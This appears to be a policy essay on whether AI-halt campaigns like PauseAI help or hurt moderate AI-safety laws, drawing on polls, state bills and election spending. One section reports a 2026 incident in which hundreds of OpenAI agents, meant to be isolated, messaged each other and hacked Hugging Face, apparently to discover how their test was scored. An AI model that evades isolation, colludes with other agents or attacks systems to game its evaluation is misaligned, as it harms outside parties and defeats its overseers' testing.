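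The German figures look worse for moderates. More in Common, a research group that studies social divisions, asked Germans whether they supported the climate and environmental movement in principle. In 2021, 68 per cent said they did, but by 2023 only 34 per cent did. Between the two surveys, members of a group called Last Generation had started gluing themselves to roads. Hendrik Meyer, who studies media coverage of climate protests at the University of Hamburg, told Climate Matters that the group's actions seem to have done more harm than good. He suspects that blocking cars offends Germans morally, much as violence does elsewhere.

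Still, other events between 2021 and 2023 could have turned people against the climate movement even without Last Generation's protests. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the German government proposed an unpopular law to phase out new oil and gas heating. Meyer and his colleagues also found that German journalists covered the two main protest groups differently. They mostly wrote about Last Generation in terms of extremism and crime, and about the more moderate Fridays for Future in terms of its goals. Right-wing populist outlets, however, treated all climate protest as criminal, so their readers would have had the most reason to think of the two groups as one.

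### Is a halt an unpopular demand?

Moderates can benefit from the contrast with radicals only if their audience finds the radicals' demand or tactics extreme. The polls below suggest that much of the public wouldn't consider halting AI an extreme demand.

The oldest figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They asked 1,099 American adults most of their questions about slowing AI between May and July 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter.

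More recent polls give similar results. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. That spring Gallup polled Americans for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. In the autumn the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 Americans. It published the survey around the time it released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

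| Survey | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, US, 2023 | "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" | 71.3% |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69.1% |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 62.9% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, 2025 | A ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, 2025 | A law making developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% |
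| Gallup, US, 2025 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |

Two of these organisations campaign for strict limits on AI, so they had an interest in finding high public support for them. The Special Competitive Studies Project had no such interest. In the poll Gallup ran for it, only 9 per cent of people wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety rules.

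The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never allow it. PauseAI could claim support from the first group and Stop AI from the second, but the combined figure doesn't show how large each group is.

Milder measures are more popular than bans, so contrast with a ban can add little to their support. In ControlAI's poll, only 13 per cent of people did not back the law on proving safety, so contrast could raise support by at most 13 points. That law is also much stricter than most of what moderates ask for. California's SB 53, for instance, doesn't require developers to prove a model is safe before they release it.

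Public support for moderate measures is therefore not moderates' main problem. They may have more trouble getting voters to care enough about those measures to change their vote, or getting legislators to spend time on them. A campaign for a halt could help by putting AI in the news, even if it doesn't make moderate measures seem more reasonable by comparison.

Someone can support a halt and still think it radical, so these results don't prove that people find a halt moderate. Pollsters could better measure the contrast between a reporting law, a conditional pause and a permanent ban by asking how radical people find each one than by asking whether they support it.

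### Who might find it extreme

People who work on AI or follow it closely may misjudge what the public thinks. Before the first AIMS survey in 2021, Anthis and colleagues asked members of an online forecasting site to predict the results. The median forecaster predicted that 24.4 per cent of Americans would support a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, but 57.7 per cent did. A legislator who similarly underestimated support for a halt would think it a fringe demand and might find a reporting law reassuringly mild by comparison.

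Better-off people may also be less cautious about AI than others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war and asked which they preferred, but didn't ask about a pause. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave control to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally, in random combinations.

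Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those that put innovation first. But the preference was weaker among people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs. Legislators and their staff mostly belong to this group, so the contrast with pause campaigns may help moderate proposals more with them than with voters.

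In the same survey, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This suggests a difficulty for campaigners who want a treaty, because a global halt would need the United States and China more than any other countries.

PauseAI uses polls to persuade politicians that its demand is popular. If it succeeds, politicians will have more reason to regulate AI, but they'll also stop thinking of a halt as extreme. Moderates would then lose any advantage they had gained from seeming reasonable by comparison, though this might not matter if legislators had become more willing to act.

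### How much the wording matters

In the AIMS survey, a sentence of argument for or against a six-month pause made little difference to Americans' support for it. The original question, which the researchers copied from YouGov, gave the arguments for a pause before asking for people's views, and 69.1 per cent supported it. A second version gave the critics' arguments instead, and 65.9 per cent supported it. The gap is about the size of the survey's margin of error.

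The format of the question made more difference. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to describe the pace of AI development, 48.9 per cent called it too fast, 30 per cent said it was fine, 2.5 per cent called it too slow and the rest weren't sure. But 71.3 per cent agreed with the statement about campaigns to slow AI down. Many respondents must therefore have supported slowing AI down without calling its pace too fast.

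One likely reason is that people tend to agree with statements in surveys. In the same survey, 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems, so some of them must also have supported the ban on AI smarter than humans. More than 70 per cent supported a ban on "robot-human hybrids", though nobody was close to building them. People may be expressing general unease about technology as much as a view on any particular policy.

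Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked a more neutral question in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and let people choose a middle answer. It found that 51 per cent of Americans supported a pause on AI research, about twice the 25 per cent who opposed it.

A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development is also a small request compared with the treaty PauseAI wants or the destruction of existing models that Stop AI demands. People might feel differently about a halt if they thought they would lose money or a chatbot they used every day, or if a politician they trusted told them that China would take the lead. Short survey questions seldom include these objections, but opponents would raise them constantly in a real campaign.

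### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of halt campaigns often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If they are right, campaigners could hurt moderates who work on those harms even if nobody confuses the two groups.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it was already causing or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

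The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. So, at least in the short run, worrying about one kind of harm doesn't seem to make people worry less about the other.

This removes one way in which campaigners might hurt moderates, but it doesn't test whether people think less of moderates because they associate them with campaigners. Participants read headlines about AI that didn't feature angry protesters, and they rated risks, not organisations. A voter can remain worried about biased algorithms and still distrust the researchers who study them. To test the effect of association, experimenters would need to vary who gives the warning and ask about a moderate group as well as the risks.

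Attention is also scarcer in a newspaper or a parliament than it is for one person. An editor with room for one story about AI might choose the one about extinction, and a committee with time for one hearing might choose the same topic. An experiment on individual readers can't detect these choices.

The extra worry could be useful to the many moderates who work on catastrophic risks themselves. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from the 2023 AIMS survey to examine who supported slowing AI down and banning its most advanced forms. People who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support both, as were people who trusted the government, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

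The public doesn't seem to divide into people who want mild rules and people who want strict ones. Someone frightened by a campaigner's warning might well support both a reporting law and a ban. But Bullock and colleagues only compared different people at one time, so they didn't show that frightening a person would change what she supports.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attack by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, gave people a much better reason to worry about AI than any protest had. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and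 that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

PauseAI's recruitment figures come from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished in October 2026. The events unfolded as follows:

- **11 to 13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face. By coincidence, Stop the AI Race held its San Francisco march on the 11th, before the public knew anything about the attack.
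- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **After the attack became public:** The number of people signing up as PauseAI volunteers doubled to about 100 a week.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack.
- **Early September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI had 681 new volunteers that week and organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin.

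If about 50 people a week were signing up before the attack, Coxon's warning brought in nearly 14 times as many. These are PauseAI's own figures, and they count people who wanted to join the radical flank. They don't measure whether people became more favourable to moderates.

The Guardian report contains only anecdotes about the wider public. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that handing out leaflets outside a London Underground station had never been so easy. Many of the people he met were worried about children's thinking skills or sloppy office work, though younger people mentioned "killing everyone" more often. A Scottish countryside charity that opposes data centres saw its list of supporters grow from 400 to 4,000, but plans for at least 21 data centres in Scotland could explain that growth without any fear of rogue agents.

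The movement was also growing before the attack. Transformer reports that PauseAI drew only a few dozen people to a London protest in the summer of 2025, compared with about 300 at the joint march there in February 2026. Some of the later sign-ups would probably have happened without the attack.

### Why campaigners can't simply take the credit

Suppose a pollster finds that support for a law on reporting AI incidents is higher in late 2026 than it was in spring. Campaigners might point to the protests they held in between, but the attack could have caused the rise. Comparing polls from before and after gives only a total:

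change in support = effect of the attack + effect of the campaigns + effect of everything else.

An overall rise in support for a law can hide harm done by protests. In a hypothetical case, if the attack raised support by 8 points and irritating protests lowered it by 2, the poll would show a 6-point rise. The protests would look successful, although the law would have been more popular without them.

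The climate summit caused a similar problem for the study of the motorway protests, but the summit and the protests overlapped only by chance. In AI, such overlaps are likely to recur because frightening incidents bring people out to protest. Coxon's resignation, for example, led to both headlines and marches within the same week. By then, AI companies were also calling for new rules, which could have persuaded some voters on its own.

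The attack may also have made campaigners who had spent years warning that AI agents might escape control sound less eccentric in August than in June. That would help the campaigners, but moderates would benefit less from the contrast with them. Because the attack happened during an evaluation, it could have persuaded people that AI needs more testing, or that evaluators couldn't be trusted to test it safely.

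Researchers could better judge whether the attack or the protests changed opinion by surveying the same people several times and asking separately what they had heard about each. If support for a reporting law grew most among people who had heard about the attack, whether or not they knew of the protests, campaigners would have a weak case that their protests caused the increase. But people who follow the news would tend to know about both, so researchers would need a large sample to find enough people who had heard of only one.

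It would be better still to measure opinion after a protest that organisers had planned well in advance, and before any incident could affect it. The San Francisco march briefly made this possible, because nearly five days passed before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the effect of a march of 400 people would have been hard to detect in a national poll. Almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, yet the change in opinion linked to its protests was tiny. If one American in ten heard about an AI march, the march would have to change support for a law by 10 points among those people to move the national figure by one point.

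## The record of AI laws and government policy since 2023

Polls can measure whether voters like a reporting law, but a few hundred legislators, officials and lobbyists decide whether it passes and what goes into it. They write letters, testify at hearings and explain their vetoes, so we can check whether halt campaigns come up in their reasons. There are three signs to look for:

- Contrast: a politician who backs a mild measure names a halt as the extreme it avoids.
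- Threat: a company accepts a mild rule to head off a halt, or something close to one.
- Association: an opponent attacks a mild rule as the work of people who want AI stopped.

One of these signs alone is not enough to show that a pause campaign led to a law or veto. A senator may mention a halt to make her bill sound mild when she already had the votes, and a lobbyist's insult may change nobody's mind. Companies that give in to a threat also have good reason to keep quiet, since admitting it would encourage more threats. The signs therefore need to be weighed against other possible causes of the same law or veto.

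### From the open letter to Bletchley Park

A week after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, the British government issued a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models. He had also announced an AI Safety Institute to test those models. Moderates had wanted this kind of government testing, but the government did not impose the pause that campaigners sought.

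The clearest contrast between a pause and more moderate regulation comes from the US Congress. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he wanted safeguards but would be very worried about simply stopping, because other countries would carry on. He and the Republican senator Josh Hawley later proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence, but Congress didn't pass the proposal.

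In Britain, the letter may have had more effect by widening the range of views people could acceptably express. In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay. In June, the government put him in charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. A year earlier, such an essay might have made him seem an odd choice.

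But a lot else happened that spring. ChatGPT was only a few months old, GPT-4 had just come out, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Six days later, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but included no call for a halt. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared, so the timing fits the statement better than the March letter. He also wanted Britain to be a leader in AI, and hosting a summit was an easy way to present it as one.

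In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and at the Bletchley summit several agreed to let governments test their models before release. They may have hoped to avoid stricter rules, but no government was threatening a halt to AI development. The stricter rules under discussion were Blumenthal's proposed licences and the European Union's AI Act, which was nearly finished.

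### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required much more than reporting. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times PauseAI's proposed limit. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that developers would have had to test for abilities such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, undergo annual audits and hold back any model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. They would also have needed to be able to switch off any model under their control, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

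The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. After a summer of lobbying and many amendments, the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Wiener did present his bill as the mild option, but he didn't compare it with a halt. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) names three harsher ideas he had rejected:

- automatic liability for any damage a model caused;
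- a licence from the state before release;
- a right for any member of the public to sue.

Moderates and consumer lawyers ask for these things too. Wiener stressed that the bill would not ban the training or release of any model, and he repeated the point about large models in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). But he was answering critics who had accused him of wanting something close to a ban, so his denial is a sign of association at least as much as of contrast.

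The critics had some basis for their objection, because the bill that Wiener called "light touch" did allow a small, conditional pause. Wiener acknowledged in his letter that the attorney general could stop a company from developing or releasing a model after proving that its behaviour posed an imminent threat to public safety, though he expected this to be extremely rare.

Some opponents tied the bill to people who wanted AI stopped. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* claimed that a wealthy AI safety movement, which had "pushed to pause AI research", had swayed legislators. A post in the newsletter From the New World blamed "Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Goldman reports that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things",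 referring to effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, made the link easier to draw by defending the bill in Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*.

This talk was less prominent in the opponents' formal arguments. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) listed seven objections to the bill: its cost to start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, damage to California's economy, vagueness, the shutdown requirement and harm to open-source models, which anyone can download and change. None concerned halt campaigns. The firm said that the attorney general could seek the deletion of a model, but that power would alarm investors regardless of who proposed it. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

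Association with campaigners also did not turn most legislators or voters against SB 1047. The bill passed both houses comfortably. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Californians favoured it by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll question whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed was fair.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom (2024) didn't mention a pause or anyone who wanted one. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and didn't account for whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said it should adopt safety protocols and "proactive guardrails".

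Alexander doesn't believe this explanation, because hardly anybody was asking for stricter rules on small models. He suspects that Newsom was repaying allies in the technology industry, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive the 2021 recall and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill who had just lost, so they had reason to think badly of the governor. Neither Newsom's explanation nor Alexander's requires a flank effect.

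### Did any company accept the bill to avoid worse?

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It wanted the bill to drop a proposed state agency, let companies decide what to put in their safety plans, and mostly punish bad plans only after a catastrophe had happened. Legislators made many of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

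Anthropic's stated reasons were about the bill itself, and it didn't argue that a mild law would save the industry from a halt. It wanted a specific rule against companies misleading the public about their safety tests, because none existed. It had already adopted the kind of safety policy the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival with no policy.

Anthropic worried about a different kind of association. It told Newsom that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate rules against catastrophe with "burdensome or illogical rules". It thought the bill's supporters had noticed this danger too late, and that provisions on matters such as cloud-computing prices had made unnecessary enemies. So in Anthropic's view, moderates had damaged their own cause by asking for too much, and PauseAI had played no part in it.

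Supporters of the bill made threats after the veto, when threats could no longer save it. According to Alexander, disappointed supporters often said that companies had rejected the best deal they would ever get, and that people much more hostile to technology would write the next bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast linked to effective altruism, asked whether safety advocates should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing a single large bill. None of them threatened a halt. The supporters' prediction was wrong in California, where the next bill was milder.

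### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their report in June 2025 favoured openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. They also can't punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model that it found to be dangerous in its own tests.

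The industry split again. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company would have preferred a federal standard but that the bill was a "solid blueprint" without one, according to *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53*. In the same weeks, Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers warned that state AI laws might violate the Constitution by restricting interstate trade, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom arguing against rules that would drive start-ups away.

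The alternative Clark had in mind was having no standard at all, although his acceptance of a rule that was not his first choice looks a little like a response to a threat. For a company that had already published a safety plan, SB 53 made this voluntary practice a legal duty that its competitors would share.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had worked in the technology industry. Like SB 1047, the bill banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would make it more like SB 53. They dropped the ban on release and reduced the fines, but kept the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027.

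### Why one bill failed and two passed

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; amended in 2026 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Required and public |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban | Ban dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
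| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Tied to the quality of the safety plan | No new liability | No new liability |

Halt campaigns were active before all three decisions, so their existence can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another. A change in their strength might, but they were stronger when he signed SB 53 in 2025 than when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by MIRI's Yudkowsky, came out two weeks before the signing. If association with campaigners had led to the SB 1047 veto, SB 53 should have been at greater risk of a veto.

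Campaigners got louder and moderate bills started to pass, as someone who believes in a positive flank effect would expect, but the bills changed at the same time. SB 53 lacked almost everything that a16z had complained about, including the shutdown requirement, the audits and the extra liability. Hochul made a similar trade in New York, where a single act changed between June and December. Both final laws left out the part most like a halt but kept the reporting duties.

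After SB 1047 was vetoed, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had opposed it, proposed that its supporters break it into smaller pieces. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, he gave audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements as examples, and SB 53 later contained the last two. He also warned safety advocates against becoming the "anti-AI" movement that their opponents accused them of being, so he evidently thought they could lose allies by being associated with people hostile to AI. But his advice on keeping those allies was mainly about what to put in a bill.

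Complying had also become easier. In the summer of 2025 most of the leading developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, committing to write a safety plan and report incidents. SB 53 required little beyond this. A company might still have disliked a state law on principle, or feared that the next one would be stricter, but it had less to gain from opposing the bill.

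SB 1047 may have produced a contrast effect after all, by making SB 53 look moderate. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, as its critics in the technology industry wanted, and a year later he could sign SB 53, a version from the same senator with the most disputed parts removed. Anthropic compared the two bills directly when it endorsed SB 53. If legislators and companies judged SB 53 against anything, it was probably SB 1047, which had nearly become law, rather than the treaty PauseAI wanted. Companies and governors may treat a more extreme demand as the alternative only if it has come that close to passing.

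We'd need two similar bills in states where halt campaigners differed greatly in strength to separate the effect of the campaigns from the effect of the bills' content. Nobody can make that comparison with only a handful of bills, all covered in the same national news.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state AI laws can also ask Congress to override them. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote came up again when lobbyists and scholars discussed preemption in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

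The rest of the story runs as follows:

- November 2025: Republican leaders tried again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports. They failed to attach the language to the annual defence bill.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out that only Congress can actually override them.
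- 20 March 2026: The White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- June 2026: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years. A safety group complained to Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
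- 19 November 2026: After Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that states could keep any law that was more protective.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would matter a great deal to moderates. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two versions. The original would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas where moderates had just won in California and New York: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

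The 99–1 vote and the failures that followed were good for moderates, but halt campaigners had little obvious part in them. Both Republican and Democratic states wanted to keep their powers. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, and Newsom both condemned Trump's order. Many legislators also wanted to protect state laws on children's safety, and in his order Trump told his staff not to override those laws in the legislation they drafted.

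Something like the threat mechanism appears here. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium on state AI laws was "you can't preempt something with nothing". Technology firms have increasingly lobbied for national standards, and they may have to accept federal safety rules in return for being freed from fifty sets of state laws. This gives moderates bargaining power, but that power comes from laws that states have passed or may soon pass, and Californian legislators contributed more to it than protesters did.

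### Leading the Future

The industry also organised against its critics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and other investors. It copied a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, and it wants a single national approach to AI instead of differing state rules.

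The sums vary with what people are counting:

| Leading the Future's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised in the second half of 2025, by its own account | $125 million |
| Raised by April 2026, by its own account | $140 million |
| Raised by April 2026, as reported in filings | More than $75 million |
| Spent independently in 2026 primaries | About $26 million |
| Spent independently in general elections, to 20 October 2026 | About $8 million |

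HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) gives the first figure, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the two for April. The spending totals are CNBC's, from filings that UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, accounts for part of the gap between money raised and money spent. It can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

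Its main target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was not campaigning for a halt. Think Big, the branch that handles Democratic candidates, spent $8.3 million trying to keep him from winning a House seat in Manhattan. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary by 39 per cent to 35.

Moderates fear that campaigners will provoke the industry into fighting every AI safety law, and the super PAC network's language fits that fear to some extent. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told the Los Angeles Times, in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), that it wouldn't hand the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". In 2025 its leaders described their opponents as a force trying to slow down the use of AI. Neither remark names PauseAI or any other halt campaign, but both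 group the sponsor of a reporting law with people who want less AI.

Even so, the super PAC might well exist without any campaign to halt AI. Its donors had money at stake in state laws like the RAISE Act, and the cryptocurrency industry had built the same kind of political operation without facing a mass movement to ban its products. The network's advertisements also did little to spread the association. According to the Los Angeles Times, its strategy was to talk about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Ads that didn't mention AI would not have told voters who supported the RAISE Act or why.

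Moderates also gained wealthy backers. Groups in favour of stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million by 20 October ($32.1 million in the primaries and $6.9 million on the general election), compared with Leading the Future's $34 million. One of them, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, half of it from Anthropic. So the fight brought moderates a powerful opponent and also made them more dependent on Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself.

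In November, most of the candidates whom Leading the Future backed in close races lost, though many of its safer choices won. Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, though electricity bills probably mattered more to them than the risk of extinction. Democrats also did well nearly everywhere, so the network's candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

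### The White House accord

The Trump administration spent the first months of 2026 trying to keep AI rules light. Then Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. By early May, the White House was considering whether to require government clearance before developers released some frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Such a requirement would be stricter than anything in SB 1047, and Mythos's capabilities had led an administration hostile to AI regulation to consider it.

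Trump still sounded opposed to regulation in September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and some developers had called for a slower pace. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

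Each company promised four things:

1. controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets up no government auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On paper, though, six companies and a hostile president agreed to outside audits, which moderates had not won in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

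Safety researchers had been working on AI audits for years, and California's SB 1047 would have made audits mandatory. In 2025 the state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which proposed that private bodies approved by the state could certify AI developers, who would then have some protection from lawsuits. The developers' incentive to seek certification came from ordinary negligence law, which long predates PauseAI. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent.

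Trump himself came close to contrasting the accord with a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that on the day he signed it he promised never to "stifle" AI, and he had said a few days earlier that the country would not put on the brakes. An accord on audits let him act on safety while rejecting a slowdown. But by then the best-known people asking for a slower pace ran AI companies, so if the accord looked reasonable beside a more drastic demand, protesters can claim only part of the credit.

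The companies had more immediate reasons to sign than the threat of a halt, which was hardly realistic while Trump was ruling out any kind of brake. These included embarrassment over agents that had hacked outsiders, and pressure from customers who wanted to know that it wouldn't happen again. The threat of regulation may also have played a part. The companies accepted a weak, voluntary promise when officials had recently discussed compulsory clearance and the party more inclined to regulate them was about to do well in an election. The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the promises into law "over time", in the text quoted by Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

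The threat of a pause may become more useful if politicians pay attention to how people now talk about pausing. In a CNBC survey in autumn 2026, 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it, while 32 per cent wanted development to continue without a pause. The first group treated a pause as a way to get regulation. A company that took these voters seriously would have a reason to help Congress pass a moderate law quickly, because the law would remove the case for a pause. The accord doesn't meet these voters' condition, since Congress had no part in it.

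## Direct action and violence against AI companies

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had used online forums run by PauseAI and Stop AI. Campaigners for a halt had had little visible influence on debates over AI laws, but the attack drew more attention to them. If association with radicals can hurt moderates, an attack like this should hurt them.

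Most direct action against AI companies has been lawful protest or civil disobedience, in which people openly and peacefully break a law and usually expect arrest. Very little has involved violence or threats of violence.

| Date | Event | Kind | Legal outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stop AI's sit-in at OpenAI | Civil disobedience | Three arrests for trespassing |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Lawful protest | None |
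| November 2025 | Threats that led to a lockdown at OpenAI | Alleged threat of violence | Suspect still missing in April 2026 |
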